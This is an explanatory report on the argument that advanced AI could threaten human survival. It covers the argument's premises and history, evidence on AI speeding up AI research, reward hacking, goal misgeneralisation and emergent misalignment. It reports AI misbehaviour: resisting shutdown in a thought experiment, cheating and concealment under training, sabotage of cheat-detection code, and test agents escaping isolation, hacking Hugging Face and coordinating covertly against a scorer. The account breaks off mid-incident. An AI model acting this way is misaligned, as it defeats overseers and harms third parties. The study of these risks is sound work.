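# The argument that artificial general intelligence threatens human survival, and three responses: alignment research, moratoria and public explanation

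## The argument in outline and where it came from

Some AI researchers and philosophers argue that machines more capable than people could kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future. The best-known proposals for preventing this are research to make AI systems behave as intended, limits on building more capable systems, and work to explain the danger to decision makers and the public. Experts disagree about the argument. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio signed a 2023 statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, while LeCun maintains that machines will not try to preserve themselves unless someone programs them to.

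### Basic terms and how developers train a model

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A superintelligence is an AI system that is far better than the best people in nearly every field. Neither term has a sharp boundary, because a system can outdo experts at some kinds of work and fail at others.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The term includes a world in which people live comfortably but can never again decide anything important, and excludes a war from which civilisation recovers, however many people it kills.

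An AI system is aligned if its goals and behaviour are those its developers intended, and misaligned if they are not. Calling a system aligned does not imply moral approval, since a system that faithfully serves a murderous developer is aligned. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, limit or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. It can be brief and local, as in a series of incidents between May and July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated software environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI realised only afterwards that its agents were responsible. The argument about human survival concerns a permanent loss of control.

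Most of the current debate is about large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A large language model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. If it gave the fragment that actually came next probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. A training program shifts every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over trillions of fragments. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as answering a question, writing software or doing a chore on a computer. A person, another model or an automatic test scores each attempt, and the program adjusts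 the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers choose the text, the tasks and the scoring, then observe how the resulting model behaves, but they never write a goal directly into the network.

### Four premises

The argument has four steps.

1. People will build AI systems that surpass them in most domains.
2. The goals of those systems may differ from the goals their developers intended.
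3. Systems with such goals would have reasons to gain power and to resist correction.
4. They could succeed, and people could not undo the result.

The conclusion depends on all of these premises. If no machine outperforms people at planning, science and persuasion, people can probably contain the damage from a badly directed one, as they contain other industrial accidents. If a superhuman system pursues exactly what its developers intended, the only remaining question is what they intended. If its goals are wrong but it gains nothing by evading correction, the developers notice the fault and retrain it, which is how engineers treat most defects. If it has every reason to seize power but lacks the means, it would try, fail and alert everyone. A successful seizure must also be irreversible, because people could recover from an AI system that held a power grid for a week.

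The conclusion depends on every premise, so it cannot be more probable than the least probable one. Premises worded with "may" and "could" establish that there is a danger, but not how large it is. Estimating its size requires assigning a probability to each step, as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did in 2021 for a similar argument.

None of the four steps requires a machine to hate people. The Singularity Institute, a research group that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, attributed the danger in 2010 to indifference: people need scarce resources to stay alive, and AI systems may have other uses for those resources. The steps don't require consciousness either. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found a fragmented discussion full of bold, poorly supported claims. A considerable share of the papers tied loss of control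 to sentience, self-awareness or some other inner state. The criticism is fair to those papers but doesn't refute the four steps, because a system can plan effectively whether or not it has an inner life. The sample also left out blogs, books and commentaries, where much of the debate has taken place. Bareis and colleagues' complaint that authors seldom consider infrastructure, corporate power or politics is harder to dismiss, because these help determine whether anyone builds superhuman systems and how much of the world such systems could reach.

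Two other routes lead to a similar end without relying on these premises. The first is misuse, in which a government or a small group could direct a perfectly obedient system to design a pandemic or permanently subjugate a population. The second is gradual displacement, in which people hand over economic and political decisions step by step, each step sensible by itself, until they no longer have a say. Neither requires a system to rebel. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas, reproduces a 1966 passage by a writer named Cade that describes gradual displacement well. Cade argued that a nation that built a superhuman machine would want its advice on policy. Restricting the machine's information would spoil the advice, while lifting the restrictions would in effect surrender the country to its judgement, and nations that held back would be dominated by those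 that had not. Alignment research does little about either route if it produces only obedience, which is one reason to treat the two routes separately from the argument above.

### From Good to trained language models

The fear that machines will take over is older than the electronic computer. In 1863, Samuel Butler predicted that machines would rule the world and called on people to destroy every one of them. In 1951, Alan Turing expected thinking machines to surpass human abilities before long and eventually take control.

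These writers did not explain how the gap might open quickly. The statistician Irving John Good offered an explanation in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Today the process is usually called recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

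Good's opening sentence makes human survival depend on building the machine early, so he was not writing a warning. He gave the condition about docility more attention in 1970, in a passage that Muehlhauser reprints, when he considered the suggestion that people could simply cut the power. Good answered that the machine could recommend its own operators, advise that they be paid well, pick older men with no fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He advised watching the machine's motivation, as one does with politicians. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge made a related argument about physical confinement. He argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would, over years of the prisoner's own time, find some "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free. Both thought experiments show that an off switch is no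 guarantee against a far more capable opponent, but they don't establish how much more capable the opponent would have to be.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) treated the remaining question, why a machine would have the wrong motivation, as a design problem. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" for systems that make real-world plans and whose actions benefit people without harming them. He ruled out any safeguard that depended on the system having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because he thought it would fail once the system improved. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could constrain the system by force, which left safety entirely dependent on getting its goals right.

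In a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks, Yudkowsky (2006) described how well-meaning researchers could go wrong by accumulating algorithms that work, without deeply understanding how the combined system works, and believing on vague grounds that it will be friendly. He also argued that human intuition about other minds is a poor guide, because it evolved to predict other humans and the range of possible minds is vastly wider. At the time, he could find no major work on the topic to cite.

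In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the underlying claim its standard name, the orthogonality thesis. It holds that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Some critics accept at least part of this. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan, a sceptic about the danger, which steps he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AI systems are not "automatically nice". But the thesis is about which minds are possible, and developers do not pick from those minds at random. Yudkowsky's own chapter illustrates this reply with civil engineers, who cannot say whether an arbitrary structure will hold thirty tons but only have to design one bridge that will. The thesis therefore undercuts the assumption that a clever machine will be kind by default, but the claim that developers will fail to give it the goals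 they intend has to be supported by evidence about how they build these systems.

The claim about power took shape in the same years. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) described a robot that resists attempts to turn it off, copies itself and acquires resources, although nobody programmed it to do any of this. Suppose a robot's only goal is to win chess games, and it compares plans by the number of wins it expects from each. It might expect sixty wins next week if it stays on and none if its owner switches it off, so a plan that keeps the owner from the switch scores higher. A plan that lets its goal be changed would score lower, because the robot judges plans by its current goal and would expect fewer wins. More computing power would bring more wins. Survival, an unchanged goal and resources are therefore useful for chess, and they would be just as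 useful for curing a disease or making paperclips. Bostrom used the term instrumental convergence for the general claim that very different final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same means.

The chess example also shows where the reasoning could fail. The robot has one stable goal, looks ahead and ranks every plan by that goal alone. A second goal that outweighed the extra wins, such as leaving the switch to its owner, would change the ranking. Omohundro allowed for this, describing the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He also argued that self-improving systems would be driven to turn their goals into explicit utility functions, which score outcomes numerically, and so would come to resemble the robot over time. Whether real systems do so is an empirical question.

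Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these strands to a wide readership. As Brundage (2015) noted in a review, its three parts follow its subtitle, covering first the paths by which superintelligence might arrive, then the dangers, then strategies. By then the argument was essentially complete, and almost all of it concerned agents that people would design and give a written goal.

Over the following years, neural networks displaced hand-designed methods across much of the field. By the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the most general AI systems were language models that had acquired their abilities through training. Good thought in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry. No such machine exists yet, but the systems that have come closest are neural networks. Yudkowsky's 2006 draft compared early researchers'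 faith in layered networks to alchemy, but networks of that broad kind have since achieved far more than the comparison suggests. His accident scenario has held up better, since developers of language models do build working systems without understanding in detail how they work.

The shift from designed agents to trained language models weakened one part of the older argument. A designed agent might take a badly worded goal literally and cause a catastrophe by pursuing it, whereas a language model usually understands what an instruction means. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought that an AI that fully understood human judgements of friendliness might need no compromises in its design. But a model can understand what people want without having that as its goal, and nobody can look up a trained model's goals in its code. Concern therefore moved to which goals training produces, and whether developers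 can identify them before relying on the model.

### What each response is meant to change

Alignment researchers try to make two of the premises false. If training reliably produced systems with the intended goals, or systems that accept correction even when their goals are slightly wrong, great capability would not lead to a struggle over control. Researchers also devise ways to supervise and restrict systems they do not fully trust, which makes it harder for a misaligned system to gain control.

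A moratorium, a binding halt by law or treaty on training more capable models, is aimed at the first premise. It would prevent superhuman systems from being built if it were permanent and universal, while a temporary one would delay them and be valuable only to the extent that people used the time well. The competition between countries that Cade described in 1966 remains the difficulty, because each country has a motive to continue while the others stop.

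Yudkowsky's institute at first put alignment research ahead of restrictions on AI, but has since reversed that order. The contents page of *Creating Friendly AI* marks regulation and relinquishment of the technology with a minus sign and selective support for research with a plus. In 2010 the institute, then called the Singularity Institute, still judged that a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce and put research on benevolent AI first. In January 2024, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, it announced that its priority was now policy and public communication, and it called for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

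Public explanation does not directly change any of the argument's premises. A legislator who accepts the argument makes nobody safer until he or she votes to fund alignment research or limit AI training, and a voter's influence is even less direct. Explanation can also have unwanted effects if a government concludes from the same argument that it must build the powerful machine before its rivals do.

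## Whether AI will surpass people, and how fast

The argument rests on a forecast that people will build AI systems that surpass them in most domains. Defenders of this forecast cite the growth in what models can do and signs that AI systems have begun to speed up the research that improves them. The evidence is good for work that a program can check, such as software, and much thinner for everything else.

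### How researchers measure capability

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then run the model on the same tasks. They fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model takes.

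Horizons have grown quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. It also reports that the doubling time fell from seven months to about four. At that rate horizons grow eightfold in a year, which would bring tasks that take a person weeks within range in 2027.

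A 50% success rate is a low standard for work that matters. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Anthropic replies that the trend looks the same at 80%, so models may reach the same horizons at that higher reliability, only later. METR put Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, at "at least" 16 hours. That is about as far as METR's current tasks can measure, so they can't be used to tell whether later models have much longer horizons.

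Other tests can no longer measure much further improvement. SWE-bench gives a model an open-source codebase and a real bug report, and the model must write a fix that passes the project's own tests. Scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Such scores overstate a model's skill if its training data included the answers. OpenAI audited a widely used version of SWE-bench in February 2026 and found that frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far, had been trained on some of the problems. It also found faulty tests that reject correct solutions, which lowers scores.

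### When progress feeds on itself

Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that can do research, and each improvement must make the next one arrive sooner. A simple growth model shows when that happens.

Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a fixed stock of chips can do. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on improving it, and that S grows at a proportional rate of

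c × S^(λ−β),

where c is a constant that sets the initial pace. The number λ is the return to research labour. If λ is 0.6, doubling the amount of AI labour multiplies research output by 2^0.6, or about 1.52. Output less than doubles because researchers duplicate one another's work. The number β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, every doubling of S makes the next proportional improvement 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as hard.

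Doubling S therefore produces 1.52 times as much research on problems that are 1.41 times as hard. Growth becomes about 7% faster, and each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last. If the values of λ and β are swapped, each doubling takes about 107% as long as the last. Software still improves without limit, but its growth rate keeps falling. When λ and β are equal, the doubling time stays constant.

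Growth accelerates if λ−β is positive, but the difference must be large enough for people to call the result an explosion. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, the doubling time halves only after ten doublings, or about seven and a half years. If λ were 1 and β still 0.5, each doubling would take 71% as long as the last, and the doubling time would halve after two doublings, or 1.7 years. If either pattern continued indefinitely, it would produce infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which is physically impossible, so something must eventually stop the acceleration.

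A shortage of compute, the processing used to train and run models, could stop it early. Researchers need compute for experiments, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. If the stock of chips stays fixed, a much larger AI workforce has to share the same machines, so extra labour adds little, which the model represents as a lower λ. Slow real-world testing similarly limits any research that depends on it. Anthropic's essay gives the example of a drug whose effects emerge only over decades of use, however intelligent the researchers are. AI research is less exposed to this delay than medicine because most of its experiments run on computers.

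Even with ample compute, the slowest part of the work limits the whole. Under Amdahl's law, if AI makes a share *f* of a project *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the project becomes 1/((1−*f*) + *f*/*k*) times faster. Making half the work eight times faster speeds up the project by a factor of about 1.8, and making that half instantaneous only doubles the overall speed. At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude produced more code.

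### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

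Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that the eightfold rise in code suggests that other work does not strictly limit how much code engineers can use, or that much of the additional code is worth little. If other work did set a strict limit, engineers who had spent half their time coding and wrote no useless code could at most double their output by coding faster. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

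Staff estimates are weaker evidence. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic research employees, the median estimate of their output was about four times what it would have been without AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticized the sample size, framing and coarse questions of an earlier staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports. People can also misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster.

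Anthropic also tests Claude on a fixed goal, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so these results are weak evidence of how much faster Anthropic trains its real models. They do show that Claude outperforms people at a narrow part of research once someone has set the goal.

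Choosing the goal is harder. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. It preferred Mythos Preview's choice to the researcher's 64% of the time, against 51% for the best model five months earlier. That improvement is evidence of better judgement. The 64% is not evidence that Claude chooses better than researchers in general, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

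Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that by August 2026 Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work end to end under human supervision, up from almost none early in the year. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Other developers report something similar in vaguer terms. OpenAI, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, has written only of "early signs" of recursive self-improvement.

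### METR's finding that progress has doubled

Code output and staff opinion are measures of the effort that goes into research. METR tried to measure how fast the models improve as a result. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal test scores, training compute, staffing data and surveys over eleven weeks between August and October 2026, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team did not try the unreleased models itself.

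Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the main measurement in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

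The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic also improved rather slowly before late 2025, which makes its later progress look faster by comparison. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic had been catching up with its rivals.

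The philosopher Toby Ord reached the same figure of 1.4 by another route. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs tend to bring a single jump in ability. Once he allowed for that jump, the remaining trend was much less steep. The technology writer Ramez Naam had asked in September 2026 where the intelligence explosion was, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Mowshowitz accepts that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. The best evidence against that reading is the scores of three unreleased models that Anthropic finished between July and October. They made a lasting change of pace look more plausible than a single jump, though three models are a small sample.

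The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. It attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this a subjective estimate and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That is compatible with a doubling overall, because by Amdahl's law, making 55% of the work 12 times faster and the rest no faster makes the whole about twice as fast.

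Readers cannot check most of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that Ord's objection misses METR's main grounds, because the test scores are only the part Anthropic let METR publish. He may be right, but hidden evidence can persuade outsiders only as far as they trust METR.

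A doubling of pace also doesn't show whether λ exceeds β. As AI systems take over a growing share of research, total research labour rises and so progress speeds up, even if ideas are getting harder to find faster than extra labour can compensate. In that case, the acceleration would fade once AI did nearly all the work. METR saw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the study and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

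### Why Anthropic had reported less than a doubling

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that its leading indicators showed an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". This differs from METR's finding partly because the August report covered models up to 15 July, while METR made its estimate in October and had scores from newer models. Infobae, in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), reports that Anthropic's estimate had reached 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's estimate was higher because METR added models not yet released.

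The August figure was also closer to two than the public wording suggested. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from numbers in the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

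The threshold requires more than a doubling of pace. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) lists three conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect two years' worth of progress, at its baseline rate, in one year. AI, rather than more staff or compute, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are consistent because one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction, but Anthropic has not published the forecasts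 behind its decision.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but could in the near future. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), reported the remark alongside his plan for a waiting period before new models help to build later ones.

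### Limits of language models and of adoption

LeCun doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that they produce text a fragment at a time, and each fragment could take the answer irretrievably off course. If each does so with probability *e*, and the errors are independent, an answer of *n* fragments stays on course with probability (1−*e*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 fragments stays on course 37% of the time and one of 10,000 fragments almost never. The growth in time horizons counts against this argument, because long tasks usually require long outputs. Models that can run their code, notice a failure and try again do not make irretrievable errors at a constant rate.

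LeCun also argues that text is a poor source of knowledge about the physical world, and that systems need an internal model of that world to plan well. Software benchmarks hardly test this kind of knowledge or planning. If he is right, language models may remain poor at running a factory or a laboratory. They could still automate much of AI research, which is done on computers, and their successors need not be language models.

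Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the step from capability to power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products and adopting them across the economy. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Where mistakes can injure people, as in medicine, caution and regulation slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would leave people time to notice and correct problems.

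This argument is persuasive about hospitals but much less so about AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as training ends, without waiting for customers or regulators. A system can also do harm without being adopted, as when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's network uninvited. Slow adoption limits how much power people give AI systems, but it may not limit how much those systems could take without permission.

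### Forecasts

Forecasts of AGI differ partly because forecasters define it differently. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but the date for a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that the wording of the questions strongly affected the answers. Both definitions are more demanding than the one used in this report, which requires AGI to do only most intellectual work. The survey also predates models that can work alone for hours.

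People who follow AI research closely have given much earlier dates since METR's finding, usually for other milestones. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, said the finding greatly raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris put the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and projected that its research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028, according to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

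A company's target for building an automated researcher is not a forecast, and such a system would be neither AGI nor superintelligence. The earliest dates assume that the acceleration will continue and that skill at tasks with clear answers will carry over to work without them. Nobody has yet shown either publicly. The latest dates come from surveys that are already old, and specialists have recently underestimated the pace of progress, as Greenblatt did. Superhuman systems are a serious possibility within a few years, but the evidence does not support a precise date.

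## How trained systems come to have goals nobody intended

The second premise is that superhuman systems may have goals their developers did not intend. Philosophers first defended it by arguing that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Researchers have since seen training produce behaviour nobody wanted, which is better evidence because it concerns systems that companies actually build.

### Whether intelligence brings good goals

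Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence could in principle care only about counting grains of sand. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that such combinations are possible but argues that people exaggerate the chance of hostile AI by treating the thesis as a claim about what is likely. The criticism is fair, since the thesis implies nothing about how likely any combination is.

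The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, say that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI will escape human control concerns general intelligence, the whole range of human intellectual abilities at a higher level. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, skill at achieving whatever goal one has. If the premises use the word in different senses, the conclusion does not follow.

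Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout, and conclude that neither sense works. A machine with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do. A machine with purely instrumental intelligence might resemble today's Go programs, which outplay people but have no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to realise that it could win by bribing its opponent, or that it could not win if someone turned it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of those thoughts would never think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

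In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Häggström replies that a machine could consider changing its goal but would need a standard by which to judge the change. Suppose a machine wants as many paperclips as possible and wonders whether to protect ecosystems instead. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it would judge the change by its present goal, and would nearly always keep that goal. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as when a stronger machine offers it a huge number of paperclips to change its goal. He leaves open some questions about what would follow if there are objective moral truths.

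His reply answers the charge that the argument is invalid, because instrumental intelligence that extends to the whole world is enough for both premises. But it assumes a machine with one fixed goal that governs even its reflection, and trained systems may have no such goal. A machine that reflects without a fixed goal is not reassuring either, because it may lack the sympathies from which people start when they revise their goals. Müller and Cannon themselves remark that some arguments favour human extinction as the ethically best outcome, though they do not advocate it. A machine that reached that conclusion by careful ethical thought would be as dangerous as one with the goal of making paperclips.

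### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, the score stands in for what the developers want, but a model can sometimes raise its score without doing what they want. Earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend is called reward hacking. In a well-known example from about a decade ago, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle and repeatedly collect the same targets instead of finishing the course.

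Training can turn cheating from a rare behavior into the usual one. Suppose developers want a model to write programs that sort any list, and they score each program by the share of ten fixed tests it passes. Honest attempts score 0.7 on average. A program that stores the ten expected answers scores 1.0 but can't sort any other list. At first, the model cheats in 1% of its attempts. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies the probability of each kind of attempt by its score, then rescales the probabilities so that they add to one. The odds of cheating therefore grow by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, each round. Cheating makes up 26% of attempts after ten rounds and 93% after twenty.

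Training can reinforce a cheat only if the model tries it, so more capable models, which can find more cheats, have more opportunities to learn them. If a checker catches a share *q* of the cheats and scores them zero, cheating scores 1−*q* on average, which is more than the 0.7 average for honest work until *q* exceeds 0.3. Cheats that the checker cannot recognise still get full marks, so training can favour concealment. The problem is worse on impossible tasks, where honest work always scores zero and any cheat with some chance of success does better on average.

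A model that stores test answers may have learned only a bad programming habit. The second premise requires a broader tendency, such as getting a high score by any available means.

### Goal misgeneralisation

A model can also learn the wrong goal from a score that is exactly right, which is called goal misgeneralisation. The learned goal matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end.

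The rules "get the coin" and "run to the end" would have served the agent equally well in training. If the coin is always at the end and is worth ten points, both rules earn ten points on every level, so the score does not favour the intended one. The network can then learn whichever rule is easier. If the coin is somewhere else in 5% of the levels, and an agent running to the end misses it there, that agent averages 9.5 points while a coin-seeking agent averages ten, so training favours seeking the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in a small share of training levels made the error much rarer.

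The problem is easy to fix once someone has noticed the coincidence. But developers train language models on far more varied material, which contains coincidences that nobody has listed. One that is hard to remove is that people can inspect and correct the model throughout training. A model that behaves well only under supervision therefore gets the same score as one that would behave well anyway. If it can recognise when someone is testing it, it could behave well during tests too.

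### Narrow training with broad effects

Both mechanisms matter more because their effects can spread beyond the task that caused them, as Jan Betley and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, and trained it further on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code without telling the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

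Further tests helped to identify the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to produce it. The model seems to have generalised from examples of an assistant harming an unsuspecting user. In January 2026 Betley and colleagues published a longer study in *Nature*, which reported misaligned answers in up to half of cases for some models.

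Researchers disagree about what the model learns. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* interprets the change as erosion of the model's earlier safety training, rather than the appearance of something new. On that reading, safety training is shallow enough for unrelated training to erode it. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that training on insecure code strengthened internal features associated with villainous characters, and that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour. Neither account implies that the model acquired a plan. It answered questions badly, inconsistently and often openly, which is not how a competent schemer would behave.

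Betley and colleagues chose their harmful examples deliberately, but in November 2025 Anthropic researchers asked whether ordinary cheating could have the same effect. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point its behaviour worsened on tests unrelated to cheating. When the researchers asked it to help write software for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, though nobody had trained it to do so.

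In one variation, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. As with the educational code, how far bad behaviour spreads depends on whether the model has learned to treat it as wrong or as permitted. The 12% figure does not estimate how often commercial models commit sabotage, because the researchers taught the model about the cheats and picked tasks where the cheats would work. But the experiment shows that a common fault in training can produce hostility towards oversight that nobody intended.

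### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a similar fault had consequences outside the laboratory, for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, with weaker safeguards than the models it gives customers. Each agent had to use one specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, and many agents became confident that their task was impossible.

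METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened. Some agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read a paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would check whether they had used the specified flaw.

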